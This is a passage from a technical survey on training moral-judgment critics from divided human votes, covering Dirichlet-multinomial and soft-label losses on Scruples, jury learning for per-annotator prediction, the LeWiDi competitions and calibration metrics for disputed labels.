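On a single story with a 6 to 4 vote, the loss keeps falling towards 1.38 as the sum grows. A critic can learn to output a smaller sum only from groups of stories that look alike to it but receive different votes. If every story in such a group received a 6 to 4 vote, the large sum in the last row would give the lowest loss. If half received 10 to 0 and half 2 to 8, the average share would still be 0.6, but the average loss would be 2.06 for the first row and 4.57 for the last. Softmax would output 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases.

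As the sum of the Dirichlet parameters approaches infinity, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss approaches the counts loss minus a constant. Using the counts loss therefore amounts to assuming that the critic's predicted split is exactly right for every story and that the observed votes differ from it only because of which voters were sampled.

### What the sum measures

The sum reflects how much vote shares vary among stories that the critic can't tell apart. A better critic might distinguish those stories, so this variation is a form of model uncertainty. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) uses the two-verdict version of the loss for the same purpose. Five readers judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated part. The model predicts a vote share and a confidence in that share,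 so its output can distinguish tweets that are likely to split readers from tweets whose vote share is hard for it to predict.

Poor-quality clips, a badly fitting model and a small panel also lower the sum, according to *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), which trains on ten votes per video clip. The paper uses the sum as one of four signals and doesn't claim that it alone measures either human disagreement or missing evidence. It also adds 1 to every parameter, which rules out predictions like (0.6, 0.4). A critic built that way can't express the belief that either nearly everyone or hardly anyone will condemn an act.

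The loss assumes that a story's voters are interchangeable and independent, but early comments on the forum can influence later votes. If they do, vote shares will vary more between similar stories than private opinion does, and training will lower the sum to fit the extra variation. So a low sum could come from voters following one another on familiar stories.

Unfamiliar stories are a more serious problem. The loss penalises a high sum when the votes on a training story contradict the prediction, but it has no term for stories unlike those in the training data. For such stories, the critic may output a low sum or carry over the high sum it learned elsewhere. Lourie and colleagues illustrate the separation of disagreement from model uncertainty with plots for one Anecdote and one Dilemma, but they don't test whether the sum is low where the predicted shares are wrong. A developer would need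 that test before using the sum to make an agent cautious.

Training can also be unstable. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) trained a network to predict a Dirichlet distribution for each spoken utterance, using labels from annotators who often disagreed about the speaker's emotion. Adding a KL term to the loss made training more stable and improved the uncertainty estimates.

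### The comparison on Scruples

Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with each of the four losses. They scored its predicted shares by cross-entropy against the soft labels of the development set. For the Dirichlet-multinomial critic they used the mean split, so its confidence did not affect the score. They also reported macro F1, which compares the critic's top verdict with the majority label and gives every verdict class equal weight, however rare.

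| Training loss | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.043 | 0.278 | 0.578 | 0.757 |
| Soft label | 1.027 | 0.346 | 0.570 | 0.764 |
| Raw counts | 1.045 | 0.239 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.027 | 0.296 | 0.570 | 0.760 |

Soft labels and the Dirichlet-multinomial loss tied for the best cross-entropy on the Anecdotes. They improved on majority labels by 0.016, which is small compared with the gap of about 0.3 to the best score that Lourie and colleagues estimate any model could reach. Training on the votes reduced KL divergence, which excludes the part of cross-entropy that no model can avoid, by roughly 5% on the Anecdotes and 10% on the Dilemmas.

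The gain is small partly because the researchers first corrected every critic with temperature scaling, which divides all of a critic's outputs by one constant fitted to the development votes. A critic trained on majority labels exaggerates vote shares in a fairly regular way, so a single constant can undo part of the error. The remaining 0.016 is the gain from training on votes after this correction.

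The researchers report one result for each loss and don't report how much repeated runs would vary. The Dilemmas allow a rough estimate. Each training pair there has five votes, so the counts loss is five times the soft loss, and the two should produce equally good critics. With RoBERTa they did, but with BERT, an older model, soft labels scored 0.594 and counts 0.598, so tuning or chance can produce a difference of 0.004. The gain of 0.016 on the Anecdotes is four times as large and probably real, especially since BERT gained 0.028 from soft labels there. The improvement also held on the test stories, where RoBERTa scored 1.046 with majority labels and 1.030 with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss.

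The F1 results are less reliable. Soft labels raised RoBERTa's F1 on the Anecdotes from 0.278 to 0.346 but lowered BERT's from 0.218 to 0.212. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss seemed to help RoBERTa on the development stories, but on the test stories its F1 was 0.302, compared with 0.305 for majority labels. These results don't suggest that learning the split reduces accuracy on the leading verdict, but they don't establish an improvement either.

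### Why raw counts failed

Training on raw vote counts gave RoBERTa no benefit on the Anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to uneven weighting, since some stories have thousands more votes than others. The results on the Dilemmas support this explanation, because counts did as well as soft labels there, where every pair had the same weight. With BERT, however, counts did slightly better than majority labels on the Anecdotes (1.074 versus 1.081).

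A critic has to predict votes on new stories, so 2,000 votes on one story are far less useful than eight votes on each of 250 stories. After the first few dozen votes, the share for that story is clear, and more votes add no information about other conflicts. Under the counts loss, much of the critic's training goes to a few popular stories, which aren't representative of the forum's conflicts.

The Dirichlet-multinomial loss also gives more weight to stories with more votes, and Lourie and colleagues suggest that evening out the weights might improve its score. But its weighting is much milder. Under its assumptions, the observed share on a story with $N$ votes is as informative about the predicted share as

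$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N(S+1)}{N+S}$$

independent votes, each on a different story of the same kind. If the parameters sum to 10, eight votes count as about five and 2,000 votes count as about 11. The popular story therefore has a little over twice the weight of the ordinary one, instead of 250 times. The ratio rises to about 13 if the sum is 100, so a very confident critic moves back towards the behaviour of raw counts. This probably explains why the Dirichlet-multinomial loss matched soft labels on the Anecdotes even though it sees the same uneven counts.

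The simpler soft-label loss is thus a reasonable default for a developer who only needs the predicted split. Using the Dirichlet-multinomial layer takes little extra work, just a different loss function and vote counts as labels. But on Scruples, its only demonstrated advantage over soft labels is that it also outputs a confidence, which nobody has checked.

### Later tests outside moral judgment

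Researchers have since repeated the comparison between soft and majority labels with other models and data. Singh and colleagues used three datasets, none of them about moral verdicts. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, about seven people rated the politeness of each text. The third dataset consists of 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with about 50 votes each on the object shown. The researchers chose these 1,103 images to cover a wide range of disagreement.

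The study kept large pretrained models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, ten times with soft labels and ten times with majority labels.

| Dataset | KL divergence, majority | KL divergence, soft | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

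Singh and colleagues' results imply that KL divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32% on the three datasets, an average of about 20%. They report an average of 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone. All three reductions are statistically significant. Accuracy rose significantly on ChaosNLI and didn't change detectably on the other two datasets.

They also tested whether the model was less certain about items that divided people more, by correlating the entropy of its predictions with the entropy of the votes. Soft labels increased this correlation by 61% on average. The average depends heavily on ChaosNLI, where the correlation more than doubled, but only from 0.13 to 0.28. On the politeness texts, which are probably closest to moral stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.29. Soft-label models are better at identifying contested items, but still do it poorly on text.

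These gains in KL divergence are larger than the 5% to 10% on Scruples, possibly because the methods differ. In Scruples, the researchers tuned every model to predict the votes and then corrected its confidence. Singh and colleagues chose each model's settings by its own validation loss, so they tuned the majority-label models to predict majority labels, and they describe no later correction. Some of their gain might disappear if they corrected the majority-label models' confidence in the same way.

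More elaborate methods haven't clearly improved on soft labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 training methods on six datasets with varied human labels. Training on soft labels and training on each person's judgment as a separate example performed best across the paper's measures, ahead of methods that trained directly on newly designed measures of agreement with the votes. Training on separate judgments is equivalent to using the counts loss, which suggests that raw counts can work well when no small group of items dominates.

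Almost all of these scores measure how closely a model matches the votes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that a close match is weak evidence that people will make good decisions with the model. A critic with a lower KL divergence predicts disagreement better, but that is only indirect evidence that an agent trained on its output would behave better.

### Showing a model one vote at a time

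A model can learn how votes split without ever receiving a fractional label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) keeps the annotator distribution fixed and changes only how the model receives it. One method, stochastic label sampling, draws a single vote at random for each item at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the airport story would be labeled "wrong" in about six epochs out of ten. Another method, multipass, cycles through the actual votes in a shuffled order, so after ten epochs the model has seen each of the ten votes once.

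The random method has the same expected loss as soft labels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q_y] = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c = H(p,q).$$

The average gradient is also the same, $q_c - p_c$ for each verdict. Sampling adds noise around this average, with variance $p_c(1-p_c)$. The variance is 0.24 for the airport story and zero for a theft that everyone condemns, so sampling adds noise only to contested items.

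Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10H. With all the votes available, cross-entropy against the votes was 0.505 for sampled labels and 0.510 for soft labels, a difference well within chance. Majority labels did worse, at 0.728. Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability away from the majority label on every image, scored 0.626. It achieved a little under half of the improvement that soft labels made over majority labels, and the rest required knowing which images people disagreed about.

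Each image had to be paired with its own votes. When the researchers gave each image another image's vote distribution, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing among ten classes. Sampling new labels more often also helped. Cross-entropy was 0.503 when they drew a new label every epoch and 0.669 when they kept each label for 50 of the 200 epochs.

They then simulated having fewer votes by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 per image. The methods that showed one vote at a time beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons, usually by 0.02 to 0.04. With ten votes, for example, soft labels scored 0.579 and multipass 0.537. This is probably because a soft label computed from few votes is inaccurate, and a model that sees the same inaccurate label in every epoch can overfit to it. The gains were indeed larger on images whose sampled votes poorly matched the full distribution, although the correlation was weak.

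This advantage is uncertain. With five repetitions per setting, none of the 12 comparisons remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The score for soft labels also worsened from 0.539 with 25 votes to 0.563 with 50. Extra votes shouldn't cause that, so chance variation may be about as large as the advantage.

The image classifier's result with one vote per epoch may also not carry over to a critic trained on the Anecdotes. The classifier trained for 200 epochs, long enough to see every vote several times. The RoBERTa models on the Anecdotes trained for two to ten epochs, so they would see only two to ten votes per story. Showing one vote per epoch would still give popular and obscure stories equal weight, which avoids the problem with raw counts.

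### When soft labels help little

Soft labels should help more when each item has more votes. With only one vote per item, the soft label and the majority label are identical. If 60% of the public would condemn the behavior in each story, a critic trained on majority labels from three votes per story would learn to output about 0.65, which is already close to 0.60. With 100 votes per story, it would output about 0.98, a large error that soft labels would correct. The tests by Singh and colleagues only partly support this prediction. The correlation with human disagreement improved most on ChaosNLI, which has the most votes per item, and least on POPQUORN, which has the fewest, but KL divergence fell least on ChaosNLI.

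The quality of the votes also matters. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) compared training methods across language and image datasets in the survey *Learning from Disagreement*. Soft labels did best on large datasets with many judgments per item from reliable annotators. On other datasets, a mixture of soft labels and "gold" labels, the answers that the dataset treats as correct, generally gave the best accuracy. This mixture isn't available for moral stories, because their only gold labels would be the votes themselves or the opinion of someone who claims expertise.

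Careless votes pull soft labels towards an even split. If a fraction $e$ of annotators choose at random between two verdicts, a true share $p$ appears in the data as

$$r = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}.$$

If one annotator in five is careless, a true share of 0.6 becomes 0.58. A developer who knew $e$ could solve the equation for $p$ and correct the predictions, but forum data provide no direct way to measure $e$.

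Errors in the original labels can also make soft labels look better than they are. Many datasets began with one label per item, and collecting several new votes both softens the labels and corrects mistakes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects on images of digits. They recruited 480 people, collected about six annotations per image, and trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

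One of their two datasets consisted of deliberately ambiguous digits that a model had generated and labelled. The new annotators' majority differed from the original label on about a third of these images. On images where the annotators all agreed, replacing the old labels with the new majority raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and switching to soft labels added another 4 to 7. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made the whole gain look like an effect of soft labels. The comparisons on Scruples and by Singh and colleagues avoid this problem because their majority labels come from the same votes as their soft labels.

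Pavlovic and colleagues also compared images on which annotators were unanimous with those on which they disagreed. On ordinary handwritten digits, soft labels reduced the strongest network's KL divergence from 1.66 to 0.67 for the disputed images, and it was 0.18 with either kind of label for the unanimous ones. On the ambiguous digits, however, soft labels also noticeably improved the two weaker networks on unanimous images. Even so, when most items in a dataset are easy, the average improvement can be small despite a large improvement on the contested ones.

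The researchers conclude that about six annotations per image are enough for a substantial benefit. Six forum votes contain less information, because a forum user normally gives one verdict, while each annotator in the study answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for all ten digits and could indicate that an image might be a 1 or a 7. The researchers also caution that results on digits may not hold for language.

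Small samples with unanimous votes are a particular difficulty on Scruples. The salesperson story received seven identical votes, so its soft label and majority label both assign no blame, and switching between them makes no difference. The critic can still predict some dissent if similar stories received divided votes.

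## Jury learning: predicting each annotator and choosing whose votes count

A critic trained on vote shares can predict that 60% of people will blame the man who left his friend at the airport, but not who those people are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object to predicted distributions for this reason. They argue that when a system has to act on a divided question, it matters who disagrees and why, as well as how many. An LGBTQ+ reader may understand a transphobic comment better than most annotators do, yet her judgment is only one vote among many in the predicted share.

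The predicted share also weights each kind of person by how many votes they cast, so a critic trained on forum votes gives the most weight to whoever comments most. Gordon and colleagues instead train a model to predict how each annotator would vote. The developer then chooses which annotators determine the verdict, and in what proportions.

A developer could also collect new votes from the people whose opinions matter for a particular use. Gordon and colleagues reply that large datasets are expensive, so most developers reuse an existing one. A developer who has only the combined labels may not know that a group dissents, and so has no reason to ask its members.

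### One prediction per annotator

The model represents the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups as embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned during training. A language model produces the text's embedding. Each group, such as women or conservatives, has an embedding learned from the votes of all its members. Each annotator also has a personal embedding, which captures how that person differs from their groups.

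Film recommenders similarly combine what a viewer has liked with what similar viewers liked. They can usually also use other people's ratings of the film, but here nobody has rated the new text, so the model has to compare its content with texts the annotator has already judged.

A Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, combines the embeddings. Its cross layers explicitly model interactions between features, so the effect of a comment about religion can depend on who is reading it. It also includes a conventional deep network, which learns further interactions. Gordon and colleagues trained the network for two epochs together with BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets. They then froze BERTweet, because such language models quickly overfit, and trained the rest for eight more epochs.

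Other annotator models give each person a separate output layer. Xu and Jurgens note that this scales poorly to thousands of annotators with few labels each, which embeddings handle better. A third family, unlike jury learning, assumes that there is one correct answer and models annotators to recover it. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each annotator is to report each label given the true quality of an AI system's output, and uses these estimates to rank systems more stably than majority voting does. That makes sense for checking whether a summary is accurate, but on moral stories it would have the same problem with sincere dissenters as MACE.

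### Filling twelve seats

The developer specifies the seats of a jury, such as six women and six men, or names particular annotators. The program randomly draws annotators who fit each seat and predicts their votes. It combines the votes by majority for a yes-or-no verdict, or by averaging for a numerical score. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the main experiment) and returns the result of the median jury, along with the share of juries that ruled otherwise. Taking the median protects the result from a few badly predicted jurors, but not from errors that affect most of them.

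Suppose the model predicts that 70% of annotators under 30 and 30% of older ones would vote "wrong" on the airport story. The table shows how twelve-seat juries drawn from a large pool would rule.

| Seats (under 30 / older) | "Wrong" votes on the median jury | Juries that blame him | Tied juries | Juries that clear him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 3 | 7 | 67.7% | 18.2% | 14.1% |
| 6 / 6 | 6 | 37.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% |
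| 3 / 9 | 5 | 14.1% | 18.2% | 67.7% |

The first composition blames the man by seven votes to five and the last clears him by the same margin, although no annotator's predicted vote has changed. The average share of "wrong" votes on a jury is

$$\bar q = \sum_g w_g\, s_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of seats given to group $g$ and $s_g$ is the share of that group predicted to vote "wrong". For the first composition this is $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. An ordinary distributional critic would give the same answer if three quarters of the votes in its training data came from people under 30. Jury learning makes these weights visible and lets the developer change them.

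Gordon and colleagues also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. If group $k$ now has $p_k$ seats and would have $p_k^*$, the search minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

while keeping the number of seats fixed and moving the average prediction across the threshold. In the airport example, the first composition has an expected 7.2 votes against the man. Moving three seats to older jurors lowers this to exactly 6, so the smallest reversal moves four seats and lowers it to 5.6. A developer can see from this how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

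The jury's composition can also depend on the comment. For example, six seats might stay the same for every comment, while the other six go to women when the comment has the #MeToo hashtag and to Black jurors when it has #BLM.

The share of juries that ruled otherwise depends on the size of the jury, although Gordon and colleagues call it a direct measure of uncertainty. With 90 younger and 30 older jurors, about 99% of juries would blame the man, even though opinion in each group would be as divided as before. The share also leaves out the model's errors in predicting each annotator's vote. The average share of votes is a better measure of how divided people are.

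### Results on toxic comments

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on the toxicity of social media comments, not on moral dilemmas. Their dataset contains 107,620 comments with five labels each, from 17,280 annotators who each labelled at least 20 comments. The annotators rated toxicity from 0 to 4 and reported their gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, among other details. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time.

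The comparison model, BERTweet trained on the combined labels, makes a single prediction per comment for all annotators. On 5,000 new comments, its predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement required information about the individual annotators.

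The improvement was larger for annotators whom the combined labels represented poorly. Among Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and among Asian annotators, from 0.83 to 0.62. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 0.29 points to 0.03.

The researchers acknowledge that some of this advantage is unsurprising, because a model that gives one answer per comment can't match five people who disagree. So they also compared how well the models predicted group averages, using 550 comments each rated by ten people. The average error was 0.27 for jury learning and 0.41 for the comparison model. With only ten raters, the average rating depends heavily on who they are, and jury learning can take that into account.

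Jury learning could help a moral critic even if its developer does not want to favour any voters. The recorded split on a typical Scruples story depends partly on which few people voted. A model of individual voters could reduce that variation by estimating how the same larger group would have voted on every story.

### What moderators chose

Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, designed twelve-seat juries for a fictional platform after reading sample comments. They could specify gender, race and political affiliation. Gordon and colleagues analysed 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the "Other" category to mean "anyone".

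The annotators in the training data were in effect a jury that was 74% White. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in that data and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. For the jurors drawn for these panels, jury learning had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the comparison model. The moderators had chosen many people whose opinions the combined labels predicted poorly.

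On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the comparison model's classifications. Reversals were more common on contested comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose classification changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

The 13.6% probably overstates how much choosing a different jury changes decisions. The comparison changes both the model and the jury's composition, and a more accurate model would reverse some decisions even if the jury matched the original annotators. Running jury learning with the dataset's own composition would separate the two effects. The figure also doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because in this method the moderators' choice of jury defines the right answer.

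### What Scruples would need

To apply jury learning to Scruples, a researcher would need to know who cast each vote, have enough votes from each person to learn their tendencies, and know something about their backgrounds. The released vote tallies provide none of this. If a story's votes split 7 to 8, the researcher can't tell whether any of those 15 people also voted on the story about the salesperson.

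The forum itself shows usernames. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, used 21,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole with 364,000 verdicts by 104,000 people, keeping only votes of YTA or NTA. They dropped everyone with five verdicts or fewer, which left 13,000 people and 210,000 verdicts, an average of about 16 each. This is below the minimum of 20 in the toxicity data. Annotator-level modelling is therefore possible on the forum, but here it meant excluding seven voters in eight.

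Background data is scarcer. Plepi and colleagues could infer gender for about 42% of these voters and age for about 16%, using phrases such as "I am a woman" and tags such as "[32F]". Voters who had not disclosed these details could not fill a jury seat that required them. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) draws on 3.6 million other comments by 13,000 forum voters, an average of about 280 each, and sorts them by the kind of personal information they reveal.

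Plepi and colleagues tried five ways of representing a voter, including a bare identifier, a summary of the person's other comments and a network linking people who had commented on the same post. Accuracy was 84% to 86% when the same stories could appear in both training and testing, but only 67% to 70% on new stories. About 71% of the verdicts in the dataset are NTA, so a model that always predicted NTA would probably have been at least as accurate on new stories.

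The models did better on macro F1, which also gives credit for recognising the less common verdict. The best scored 56% on new stories, compared with about 42% for always answering NTA. But a model given only the voter's identifier scored 55%, so the voter's other comments added little. New stories are the relevant test because a moral critic always has to judge new conduct. The models may have done poorly on them partly because they received a story's short title instead of its full text.

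Grouping voters by how they vote would avoid the need for background data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes clustering annotators by their agreement with one another, and compares models of these clusters with models of individuals. The forum has little data for this method because few voters judge the same posts. In Plepi and colleagues' network, only about 1.5% of possible voter pairs (about 1.3 million) had commented on the same post. For most pairs, the method would have to estimate agreement from their votes on similar stories.

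### Whether background predicts a vote

Jury learning allocates seats by group, so it matters how well group membership predicts a person's vote. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators. The ratings covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

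For annotators who also appeared in training, demographic details improved predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number didn't help substantially. For new annotators, neither improved predictions noticeably over the text alone, so the model had learned almost nothing about how demographic background relates to ratings.

Orlikowski and colleagues then examined why the demographic details had helped. The gains were largest for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. The model apparently used the details to tell individuals apart, much as it used the identifying number.

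Other results are more favourable to demographics. Gordon and colleagues' group-only model reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, though they didn't test a model given only annotator identifiers. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic details improved predictions and identifiers made them worse. Xu and Jurgens describe the evidence on demographic conditioning as mixed. None of these tests used moral dilemmas.

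Even if background barely predicts individual votes, it can affect a jury's verdict. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another would blame the man at the airport. Knowing someone's group lets a model guess their vote correctly only 55% of the time. But a large jury drawn from the first group would usually blame him, while one from the second would usually clear him. Small differences between groups matter most on close stories, which fits the finding that the moderators' juries mainly reversed contested classifications.

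The known differences are even smaller on the forum, where the gender preference that Hou and colleagues measured barely changes a story's expected vote. Allocating jury seats by moral outlook might make more difference, because moral values are linked to judgments of offensiveness, but nobody has surveyed the Scruples voters about their values.

Identifying individual annotators also helps models predict disagreement. In Orlikowski and colleagues' tests, models given annotator ID numbers predicted the spread of ratings on contested texts more accurately than models given only the text. The choice of model made much less difference on texts where people mostly agreed.

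### The Learning With Disagreements competition

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict divided human judgments on the same datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which attracted 15 teams. In the first task, teams predicted the vote distribution for each item, and in the second, they predicted each annotator's answer. The table compares the best system on the second task with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer.

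| Judgment | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Baseline error | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one text implies another | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

For irony and implication, the error is the rate of wrong answers. For the two rating scales, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's rating, as a fraction of the scale.

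The systems predicted individuals very well on the last two datasets, but under conditions that a moral critic wouldn't have. The same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers in writing, and the best systems used those explanations as input. When an agent is considering a new action, its critic can't use the jurors' explanations because the jurors haven't judged that action yet.

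The irony task is probably the closest match to a verdict of blame or no blame. The winning team reduced the error on it by only about 9%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard. But the sarcasm dataset had even more annotators and fewer labels from each, and its error fell by about a third. Sarcasm was rated on a six-point scale, where personal habits, such as always giving high ratings, may be easier to detect than in yes-or-no answers. If so, a person's forum votes will be about as hard to predict as their judgments of irony.

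*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, a language model first trained on more than 40 datasets containing disagreement. To predict a person's answer, the model used as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit in its input. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these examples produced large gains and that demographic details had a negligible effect. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model, so demographic details may help when a model makes less use of a person's past answers.

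Predicting each annotator's answer can also help predict how the votes split. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, the runners-up Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted each annotator's answer from ten examples and added up the predictions, which gave competitive vote distributions. All three top systems worked this way. On irony, though, a team that used no information about annotators tied for first place at predicting the distribution. A developer who wants only the split among the original voters can therefore train on soft labels without modeling each person. Individual models become necessary when the developer wants to count some voters more than others.

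Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether systems can predict the judgments of people who weren't in the training data. Jury learning has the same limit in practice, because it draws its jurors from the annotators in the dataset. If an agent's users differ from those annotators, choosing different jurors can make the jury more representative of the users only as far as the pool allows.

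### Who composes the jury

One objection to jury learning is that it encourages stereotypes, because reserving a seat for a Black woman suggests that all Black women would vote the same way. Gordon and colleagues reply that this is why they model individuals instead of one typical member per group. Their interface shows where each juror falls within their group's range of opinion, and it does not fill a seat from a group with too few annotators. They concede that the final verdict still hides some of this variation.

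The reply is strongest for annotators with many recorded votes. When votes are sparse, the model relies on the group embedding, and Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions from small subgroups may then reflect stereotypes, so a method intended to amplify a minority's opinions could misrepresent them. Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for each group and having the people concerned help check the model.

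Jury learning also gives considerable power to whoever allocates the seats. A developer could leave out a group that objects to a product, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that selecting racist jurors will produce a racist model. They argue that ordinary training also involves a choice of jurors, which no one notices, as the 74% White jury in their data illustrates. They want organisations to publish the makeup of their juries and let affected people try alternatives and challenge the exclusion of jurors, as lawyers can in American courts. They also insist that organisations remain responsible for their classifiers' decisions.

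Publishing the jury's composition is better than leaving it implicit, but it may not be enough when the jury's verdict becomes an agent's reward. A developer may profit from an action that the current jury condemns. The developer could then use the search for a counterfactual jury to find the smallest change in seats that makes the action acceptable, and the new composition might look as reasonable as the old one. Fixing the seats before anyone sees the verdicts would make this harder, but it would not settle which composition is fair. Xu and Jurgens find that evaluations in this field mostly report differences between groups without defining a fair result.

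Gordon and colleagues leave privacy more open than any other objection. Jury seats defined by sexual orientation or disability require sensitive data about annotators, which an attacker might recover by linking the dataset to other records. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about this risk and studying differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one person. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that this protection could reduce accuracy, since demographic details helped most when they singled someone out. The privacy problem would be worse on the forum, where a researcher would be profiling people who commented on a stranger's quarrel and never signed up to be annotators.

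## Testing whether a critic matches the spread of human judgment

A developer who has trained a critic on vote shares, or assembled a jury of predicted annotators, needs to know how closely the output matches how people vote. The usual test is accuracy, the fraction of stories on which the critic's top verdict matches the majority label. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the predicted vote shares are right, because a critic that gives the airport story a 0.6 probability of "wrong" scores the same as one that gives it 0.99.

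On stories that divide opinion, accuracy also depends on who happened to vote. In the earlier example, 60% of the public would condemn the author of each story and ten people vote on each, so about 27% of the stories get the label "not wrong". A critic with exact estimates of public opinion would answer "wrong" for every story and be marked incorrect on that 27%.

### Calibration against the majority label

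The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins by the probability of the top verdict and compares the average probability in each bin with the accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions.

Accuracy here again means agreement with the majority label. Suppose people voted 6 to 4 for "wrong" on each of 100 stories, and a critic outputs 0.6 for "wrong" on all of them. Its top verdict always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1. Its average confidence is 0.6, so its error, the gap between them, is 0.4. The critic could reduce the error to zero only by outputting 1.0 for every story, as if everyone had agreed.

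Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* by comparing RoBERTa with an "oracle" on the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI. The oracle outputs the recorded share of annotators who chose each label. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, while RoBERTa's was 0.14. Lower ECE is better, so the measure ranked RoBERTa above a classifier that matched the human judgments exactly.

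They recommend comparing each prediction with the votes on the same item. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance,

$$\tfrac12\sum_c |q_c-p_c|,$$

which for two verdicts is just the difference between the predicted share and the recorded one. They also compare the entropy of the prediction with the entropy of the votes, and check whether the critic ranks the verdicts in the same order as the voters did.

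The distance needs a reasonable number of votes per story. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a critic gets its best expected score by predicting the true shares. This is correct when the test set contains the exact shares, but not when it estimates them from a few votes. If 60% of the public would condemn the man at the airport and the test set has one vote on his story, a critic minimises its expected distance by outputting 1.0. With eight votes, the best output is about 0.63, so the distortion is small. Cross-entropy avoids the distortion because its expected value is lowest at the true shares however many people vote.

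*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a calibration metric for labels that are themselves probabilities. However, a critic could pass any metric that only compares averages over groups of stories by predicting the forum's overall vote shares for every story, even though its predictions would be the same for a theft and a missed airport pickup.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to using the share of annotators who chose a label as a general standard for calibration. If 101 independent judges each have a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly, their majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a vote share of about 60% badly understates how likely the majority answer is to be correct. The paper criticises Baan and colleagues for ignoring that this effect occurs in only some domains. The criticism is sound for factual questions, but a moral critic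 of the kind discussed here is supposed to predict how people vote, so it should output the vote share.

### What temperature scaling can correct

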